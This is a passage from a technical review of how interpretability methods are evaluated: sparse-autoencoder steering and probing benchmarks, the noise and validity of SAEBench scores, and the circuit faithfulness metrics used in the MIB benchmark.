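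Wang and colleagues later used the same steering test. The judge rates each of the three qualities 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any quality gives 0, so a response that repeats "cake" endlessly scores 0. In a second test, the methods had to detect each concept in texts, including texts that used a related word in another sense. The table shows averages over the four layers.

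| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
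| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, which is among the simplest methods, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the concept's direction. With 144 labelled examples per concept, it beat SAEs at both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts much better than the SAE latents labelled with those concepts.

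The automatic labels accounted for much of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a latent instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. They acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Using labelled examples did not improve steering, though, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

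Being good at one task said little about the other. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than SAEs.

Wu and colleagues also drew a trade-off curve whose axes both measure outcomes users care about. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, so they plotted the concept rating against the instruction rating at different strengths. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating. Unlike L0 and FVU, these ratings apply to any kind of method, so one plot can include an SAE, a probe and a fine-tuned direction.

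### Replies from supporters of SAEs

#### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that *AxBench* used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes next, and few do both. When they strongly amplified a latent that is active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school". Another latent, which strongly promotes "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

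They therefore give each latent an output score. To compute it, they amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, and check whether words associated with the latent's direction become more likely. Then they discard latents with low scores. The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-9B, along with the results Wu and colleagues reported.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
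| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly their gain over the *AxBench* figures. Their unfiltered results were already higher than those figures, so something in their procedure other than the filter must account for part of the gain. Compared with their unfiltered results, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

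The filter itself seems to work. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their own SAEs, steering scores rose by 70% to 80% on all three models, though selecting by the change in confidence raised them more.

A filtered average is less useful to someone with a particular concept in mind, who still needs another method if the filter removed that concept. In *AxBench*, each concept belongs to one latent, so discarding a latent also discards its concept. The filtered figures cover only concepts that SAEs can steer, while those for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. In a related test, a threshold a tenth as strict as the one in the table already removed about 60% of latents.

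#### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, with subjects ranging from cooking to law. For example, a latent matched "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

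On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but below prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from better labels and the choice of concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from *AxBench*, where it was an average over different concepts, so it isn't directly comparable with their own results. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to write about. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label. That supports their claim that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't replace testing LoRA on the same tags.

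Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs steered about equally well at very low L0, around 10, and at higher values. They present this as contrary to Wang and colleagues' finding that readability was most closely associated with steering in the sparsest SAEs. Both results can be true, because one concerns how well the SAEs steer and the other concerns how closely steering correlates with readability. For someone choosing an SAE, moving along the frontier may therefore matter less than finding the right latent in the dictionary. Even that won't always be enough, since the same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

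#### Are these the right tests?

Prompting may also be an unfair baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage that interventions on activations can't easily match. They recommend steering mainly for checking what a latent does. This is reasonable for research, but someone who only wants text about baseball has no reason to discount prompting's results because of that advantage.

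A stronger objection is that both benchmarks start from a known concept. Difference in means and logistic regression need labelled examples, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts before anyone knows what to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a slight advantage, so an SAE's loss to logistic regression does not prove that its latents are wrong.

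Their own examples offer some support for using SAEs to discover problems. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of those labels were wrong. On the mislabelled examples, this latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

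Kantamneni and colleagues could also reach both findings with logistic regression, by inspecting the examples whose labels differed from its predictions or the tokens on which it was most active. But they had already noticed the problems through the SAEs, and confirming a known problem is easier than finding a new one. A fair test would give separate groups of researchers different tools and count the problems each group finds, but neither benchmark does this.

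#### Predicting which latents will steer

Because the choice of latent matters so much, recent work has looked for better ways to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer comparably well. The paper suggests adding these latents because a large dictionary may have split one concept across several latents.

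*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) also uses the similarity between directions, but to predict how strongly one must amplify a latent to get a fixed effect. It counts how many other latents have similar directions and measures how similar the closest one is, without running the language model. The best rank correlation with the required strength had an absolute value of 0.55. On Qwen3-8B, these measures could identify latents that responded to steering but could not rank the responsive ones. In both models tested, the predictions were weaker in deep layers.

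## Can the benchmark scores themselves be trusted?

SAEBench ranks types of SAE by evaluating each SAE once. One type may rank above another because of random choices in the evaluation, and even a repeatable score may measure the wrong thing. Chanin looked for both problems in six scores: RAVEL, automated interpretability, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of sparse probing uses 5 datasets, and the newer one uses the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

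### Repeating an evaluation

Chanin evaluated one public SAE five times, with a new random seed each time. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in its scores is noise from the evaluation. The table shows some of the results. In it, s is the standard deviation of the five scores, and relative noise is s divided by their average. The smallest reliable difference is 3.93s, the threshold for comparing two SAEs evaluated once each.

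| Score | Average | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

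TPP's relative noise is high partly because its scores are close to zero. Still, with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. With 10 removed, the average score is 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, so another SAE would need a negative score to be reliably worse.

These thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurements on three more and reports that s varied by up to a factor of about two, but the paper's tables show larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents removed, s was 0.060 on GPT-2 Small and 0.007 on Llama-3.1-8B. A reliable threshold therefore requires measuring s on the SAEs being compared.

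### Telling SAEs apart

A noisy score can still be useful if the SAEs differ a lot. To see how much they differ, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them at many points during training. One group contained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. The other contained four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained with three seeds. These variants differed only in how many smaller parts of the dictionary, from one to four, had to reconstruct the activation at each training step.

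Chanin divided the spread between the very different SAEs' average scores by how much a single SAE's score typically fluctuated from one point in training to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 10.4 for KL divergence, between 5.4 and 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. RAVEL and automated interpretability gave almost the same result when repeated on one SAE, but they separated even the very different SAEs much less clearly than reconstruction error did.

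The scores also agreed with each other less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Each correlation compares two orderings of only four SAEs, so neither average is precise. But a drop would be expected if the real differences between similar SAEs are small compared with the noise.

For the similar SAEs, Chanin examined 34 scores, counting each setting of a test separately, and calculated what share of each score's variance came from the choice of variant. In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven scores passed that mark:

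- squared error, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions;
- the share of latents that are ever active;
- probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five;
- RAVEL.

Chanin describes the first four of these as reconstruction measures, but the share of active latents isn't one, and the other three largely measure the same thing.

The exact list is uncertain because the simulation treats all scores as independent, although the nine scores from one training run share a seed. A rough F test on the published shares allows for this by comparing the spread between variants with the spread between seeds. RAVEL fails this test, with an F of about 2.9 where 4.1 is needed, and its ranking of the variants differed widely across the three seeds. KL divergence, which is not among the seven, passes with an F of about 9.

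The same variant scored best under all three seeds on nine of the 34 scores, compared with about two expected by chance. On another nine, a different variant scored best under each seed, but chance alone would produce about 13 such cases. So some scores can separate similar SAEs, and a developer needs several training seeds to find out whether a particular score does.

### Scores that fall during training

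In the group of very different SAEs, most scores improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores got worse at some settings. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed only 10, in one case by 0.065 per billion training tokens.

Chanin assumes that more training should make an SAE better, and so treats a score that falls during training as faulty. That assumption is reasonable for reconstruction but less certain for disentanglement. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstruct better but show more feature absorption, and longer training might also improve one quality at the expense of another. We need SAEs of known quality to tell whether the score is faulty or the SAE got worse.

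### Comparing scores with known features

Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs of five types, again with 4,096 latents each, on the synthetic activations of *SynthSAEBench*. The probing tasks were to predict whether a particular feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was present. SCR and TPP also used synthetic features in place of concepts such as gender and profession.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true ones. A good score should correlate strongly and positively with MCC. "Few", "more" and "most" mean 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed latents for the other two tests.

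| Test | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing did reasonably well throughout. Its main weakness was that its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

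TPP had no relation to MCC with 10 latents removed. With 500 removed, the correlation was 0.60, but it was higher (0.71) when the test used rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn. This suggests that TPP responds to something other than how well the SAE isolates the feature. The results also conflict with the training test, where TPP improved with 10 latents removed and declined with 500, so neither setting passes both tests.

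SCR's reliability depends on how many latents it removes. With 10 removed, it tracked MCC about as well as probing with a single latent did. But a perfect dictionary, made from the 4,096 most frequent true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the unwanted concept in each task consists of only one or two features, so removing 10 latents from a perfect dictionary also removes at least eight that represent something else. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse.

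Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the synthetic data changed, for example when features were present more often. Each of those correlations comes from only five SAEs, so chance could explain much of the range. A clearer sign of fragility is that raising the batch size used to train SCR's probes from 16 to 64 lowered its correlation from 0.79 to 0.54. (These two figures include a few deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect dictionary.)

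Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence supports this for TPP, and for SCR when it removes 50 or more latents. The evidence against SCR is weaker when it removes 10 or 20 latents, but still strong enough that researchers should not choose between two methods based on SCR alone.

Passing the audit is also limited evidence that a score is right. The training tests used one layer of one language model, with a single seed for the very different SAEs. The similar SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens and may not have converged. The synthetic test excluded automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text and a real language model. RAVEL's low noise shows that its scores are repeatable, but nobody has checked them against known features.

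### Precise scores and relevant scores

Reconstruction error separated SAEs best in both groups, but it can consistently rank the wrong SAE higher. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 too low, a dictionary of feature mixtures had a smaller error than the correct dictionary, and running more seeds would only have made that wrong ranking look more certain.

Under all three seeds, among the similar Matryoshka SAEs, the variant that used a single smaller part of the dictionary per step had the lowest squared error, but the variant that used two did best at probing on 113 datasets with five latents. Both results are repeatable, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. A developer choosing between the two variants has to decide whether accurate reconstruction or easy detection of concepts matters more.

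Averaging over more datasets and training seeds can make a score more precise but not more relevant. Chanin suggests using more datasets, training the internal probes more carefully and choosing the tested latents in a repeatable way. For automated interpretability, testing the same 1,000 latents every time cut the relative noise on the 65,000-latent SAE from 0.5% to 0.2%.

Even the most reliable task score does not test the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. Both probing scores and the automated interpretability score stayed the same, because these tests use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Someone who stops using SCR and TPP therefore needs another test of the decoder, such as RAVEL or a direct test of steering.

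### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

Two of Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench were on SCR and TPP. The other three were on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

- Absorption was not part of the audit. Matryoshka's large lead is credible as evidence about that fault, which its training is meant to prevent, but it doesn't show that the SAEs are better in general.
- RAVEL had very little evaluation noise and reacted strongly to the shuffled decoder, so this lead has the best support of the three.
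- Sparse probing is less convincing. Karvonen and colleagues used the version with 5 datasets and one latent, and they say themselves that the scores fell within a narrow range. Among the similar SAEs, the training seed accounted for 71% of this score's variance and the variant for 5%.

Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents for SCR, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with MCC in the synthetic test. Matryoshka's lead of 30% to 40% on SCR was also well above the evaluation noise. The SCR win is therefore doubtful but not refuted, whereas the TPP win should be given almost no weight. Matryoshka SAEs still look better than their position on the frontier suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker than five wins out of eight would imply.

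### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a score is to apply it to an SAE that can't have learned much. If the SAE still scores well, a high score is weak evidence of learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stay at random values while the rest is trained. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The idea came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved.

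The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | FVU | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but those figures come from the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches them on every score. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but not on RAVEL, where leaving the model untouched would score 0.5, with no success at the intended change and full success at preserving everything else. The frozen encoder does slightly worse at probing than the best single neuron, which scored 0.65 in SAEBench.

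The soft-frozen SAE comes closest overall, but it is not really random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. The paper calculates that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a perpendicular feature, lowered the RAVEL score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

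Across three layers of two language models, fully trained SAEs scored significantly better than the other versions in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. On two of the three layers, every version, including the fully trained one, scored close to 0.5 on RAVEL, so the near-ties there are weak evidence of what training adds.

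The results do show that absolute scores are misleading. Random directions can account for most of a probing accuracy of 0.72, so that score alone doesn't show that the SAE learned concepts. The paper's explanation is that among more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Automated interpretability has the same problem, since the soft-frozen SAE scores 0.88 and the fully trained one scores 0.90. The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap for each score. It presents the findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

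### SAEs for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. The random models have learned nothing about language, so a score that measures learned concepts should be much lower for their SAEs.

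Readability was measured with fuzzing. In this test, one language model describes a latent, and a judge then sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where a token received a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

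Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "nature" or for a full stop, and such a latent is very easy to describe.

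A commenter in the online forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave the same explanation, pointing out that all three random-model latents shown as samples in the paper responded to single tokens. The commenter also quoted an earlier experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could make little sense of the latents not tied to a single token. This explanation defends SAEs more than the score, because if latents for single words earn top scores, a high average doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the language model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

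Karvonen and colleagues responded by running several SAEBench tests on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. Sparse probing and SCR scores were much better for the trained model, but automated interpretability scores were only slightly better, even though they came from a different test from fuzzing. TPP scores were higher for the untrained model. They caution that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy, which starts lower on an untrained model. The sparse probing result needs the same caution, because probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one. Part of the SAEs' advantage in sparse probing therefore comes from the language model itself.

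## How are circuits and input attributions compared?

Circuits also have a trade-off curve, between size and faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) around this curve.

### The faithfulness curve and its two areas

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour survives. In MIB, each prompt has a counterfactual partner, such as the same sentence with one name replaced, and the disabled parts take the values they would have on the partner. The behaviour, m, is the model's score for the prompt's correct answer minus its score for the partner's correct answer. Faithfulness is then:

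f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 for nothing, because the disabled model behaves as if its input were the partner. A circuit with m = 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A value above 1 means the circuit's output favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model's does.

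Most discovery methods give every edge (a connection between two components) an importance score, so a researcher can get a circuit of any size by keeping the top-scoring edges. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve with two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

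The table computes both for an invented curve with fewer sizes. Each stretch contributes its width times its average height.

| Share of edges | f at start and end | Adds to CPR | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 0 and 1.0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| 10% to 20% | 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 20% to 50% | 1.4 and 1.2 | 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
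| 50% to 100% | 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.11 | 0.21 |

A second method whose curve also reaches 1 at 10% and then stays there has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05. The first method scores better on CPR, and the second scores better on CMD.

Both areas use a linear size axis, on which circuits with less than 1% of the edges take up 1% of the range. With MIB's ten sizes, the four measurements at 1% or below have a combined weight of 1.4%, while the single measurement at 50% has a weight of 40%. Raising f from 0 to 1 at all four small sizes would therefore improve CPR by 0.014, as much as raising f at 50% from 1 to 1.035. Yet a circuit with half of the model's edges is hardly readable as an explanation. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% would count for a third of the total. The choice of scale can therefore change which method ranks first,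 as it can with the hypervolume.

The wide last stretch also raises the CPR of useless methods. If a circuit with half of the edges restores nothing, f still rises from 0 to 1 over that stretch, which adds 0.25 to CPR. Random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, so a CPR of 0.3 is no better than random.

### Results on MIB

MIB includes four tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though only some of them can do each task. Developers submit their circuits to a leaderboard, which tests the circuits on private data.

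Edge activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly by replacing one edge's value at a time, which takes a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A version with integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging several gradients. The table gives CMD for some of these methods. Its last column shows the probability that a true edge outranks a false one in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit.

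| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Hard science, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
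| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average. Methods that select whole components did worse, partly because MIB measures size by counting every outgoing edge of each included component.

Edge activation patching had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 but ranked true edges below false ones in the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of this. Another likely cause is that testing edges one at a time misses how they interact. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Disabling either of the first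 two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Disabling both lowers the output to 0, so both matter even though each looks irrelevant when tested alone.

#### Finding one variable inside a model

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores one intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. Mueller and colleagues copy the candidate features from the model's run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into its run on 17 + 25. If the features hold the carried digit, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of interventions that give the expected answer.

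Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains directions to do well at this kind of intervention. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the best neurons or SAE latents. As a baseline, they copied the whole activation vector. The table gives averages over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct colour, Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
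| Country of a city, Gemma | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried digit, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Neurons beat SAE latents in all 16 combinations of variable and model that included both, by 1 to 14 points. When only the best layer for each is compared, SAE latents were ahead in three of the 16, by one point each time. DAS usually did best, as expected from its training. These results fit earlier findings that SAEs did poorly against simple baselines in probing and steering. The same objection applies here, because the test starts from a variable that researchers had already named. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the models don't store one, so they aren't clear evidence against any method.

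#### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams. One team, Nikankin and others, noticed that an edge's importance score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. They discarded such edges, filled part of the circuit with the most positive remaining edges, and chose the rest by absolute value. Another team, Mondorf and others, averaged the scores of four methods.

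Nikankin's team had especially strong CMD scores and Mondorf's had the best CPR, so Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. Many of the differences are small. On name completion with GPT-2, the two teams' CMD scores were 0.02 and 0.03. The averaging method has results for only three combinations of task and model. The metrics' rankings differ more clearly on colour questions with Llama, where Nikankin's method had a better CPR than any gradient-based edge method (1.22 against at most 1.05) but a much worse CMD (0.45 against at most 0.16).

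In the other track, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its score for a city's continent on Llama from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, by computing the variable itself. Flexibility is therefore a hidden axis of comparison, like dictionary size for SAEs. A simpler nonlinear version did about as well as the more flexible one, which makes the gain more credible but doesn't rule out this problem.

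### Should components that hurt performance count?

Some components lower the score of the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out does the task better than the full model and has a higher CPR. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had used "faithfulness" to mean both finding what supports a behaviour and finding everything that affects it. They consider both goals valid and created CPR for the first and CMD for the second.

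MIB usually computes a method's two scores, CPR and CMD, from different circuits, so a method chosen for doing well on both may have no single set of circuits that does. The CPR circuits keep the edges with the most positive scores, while the CMD circuits keep those with the largest absolute scores. For any one curve, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. But on name completion with GPT-2, attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so the two scores must come from different curves.

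A high CPR is a poor reason to call a method faithful. Edin and colleagues use it to call GIM faithful, their method for handling interactions such as the one in attention. GIM's average CPR is 2.13, against 1.56 for integrated gradients on the inputs, while the two are about equal on CMD. In the example where m is 4 for the full model and −4 for nothing, an average f of 2.13 corresponds to an m of about 13. Circuits with an m about three times the full model's describe its behaviour badly. They may still be good at showing which edges support the correct answer, and Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM distinguishes helpful edges from harmful ones better.

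*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives a more extreme case, comparing a new method, JuntaLearner, with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of task and model. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its curve goes far above 1. MAttr's average CMD is about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner, and is even higher than the CMD of random circuits in MIB.

Other papers treat the direction of an effect differently. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) uses an absolute version of CPR, so a circuit with a strong effect scores well whether it raises or lowers the target. This makes sense for finding influential parts, but the score can't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's behavior. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, reports negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, so users can see when a circuit does worse than the fully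 disabled model.

CMD can miss errors that cancel each other. If a circuit leaves out one component that adds 2 to m and another that subtracts 2, its f is still 1. Disabling the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does, can reveal some of these omissions. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest should do no better than the fully disabled model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar test alongside size, accuracy and the KL divergence from the full model. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100, but the results in MIB show that this is a low standard.

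### How the score depends on the method of disabling

Researchers can't simply remove the parts of the model outside the circuit, so they must choose what replaces those parts' activations. The main options are zeros, the average activation over many prompts, and the activation on a counterfactual prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much this and similar choices matter, using a circuit of 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and others had proposed for name completion in GPT-2.

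Wang's team had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. They disabled whole components by replacing their outputs with averages, and they treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Disabling edges instead of components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well above 100%. Using counterfactual values instead of averages lowered the score, and ignoring token positions lowered it further. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

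The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's preference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, for an average of 140%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found that the circuit often matched the model poorly on individual prompts, even where it did well on average.

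These differences partly reflect different tasks. Averages and counterfactual values remove only what varies between prompts, so a circuit tested with them can rely on the rest of the model for the information that the next word is a name. Zeros remove that information too, so the circuit has to include whatever produces it.

Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Replacing its value with a counterfactual one therefore changes nothing, so the correct circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does need the edge when the replacement value is zero. An earlier study had tested algorithms that use counterfactual values against the circuit that is correct for zeros, so they seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct for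 counterfactual values, and had every algorithm score individual edges, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

Later work has mostly standardized the procedure, but the dependence remains. MIB tests every method on the same counterfactual pairs, and methods that search with counterfactual values do better than methods that search with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then matches the test. When scored against the known circuit instead, attribution patching does better with averages (0.78) than with counterfactual values (0.73). This result comes from one model, but it suggests that some of the advantage in CMD comes from the match between search and test.

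*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits by giving the disabled edges counterfactual values. Using average values instead reduced accuracy to 0.00 for two circuits that complete program documentation, one with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 in Llama-3.2-3B. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper finds that sensitivity to the choice of values tends to grow with the share of edges disabled, so the score is least certain for small circuits, which are the ones people can read.

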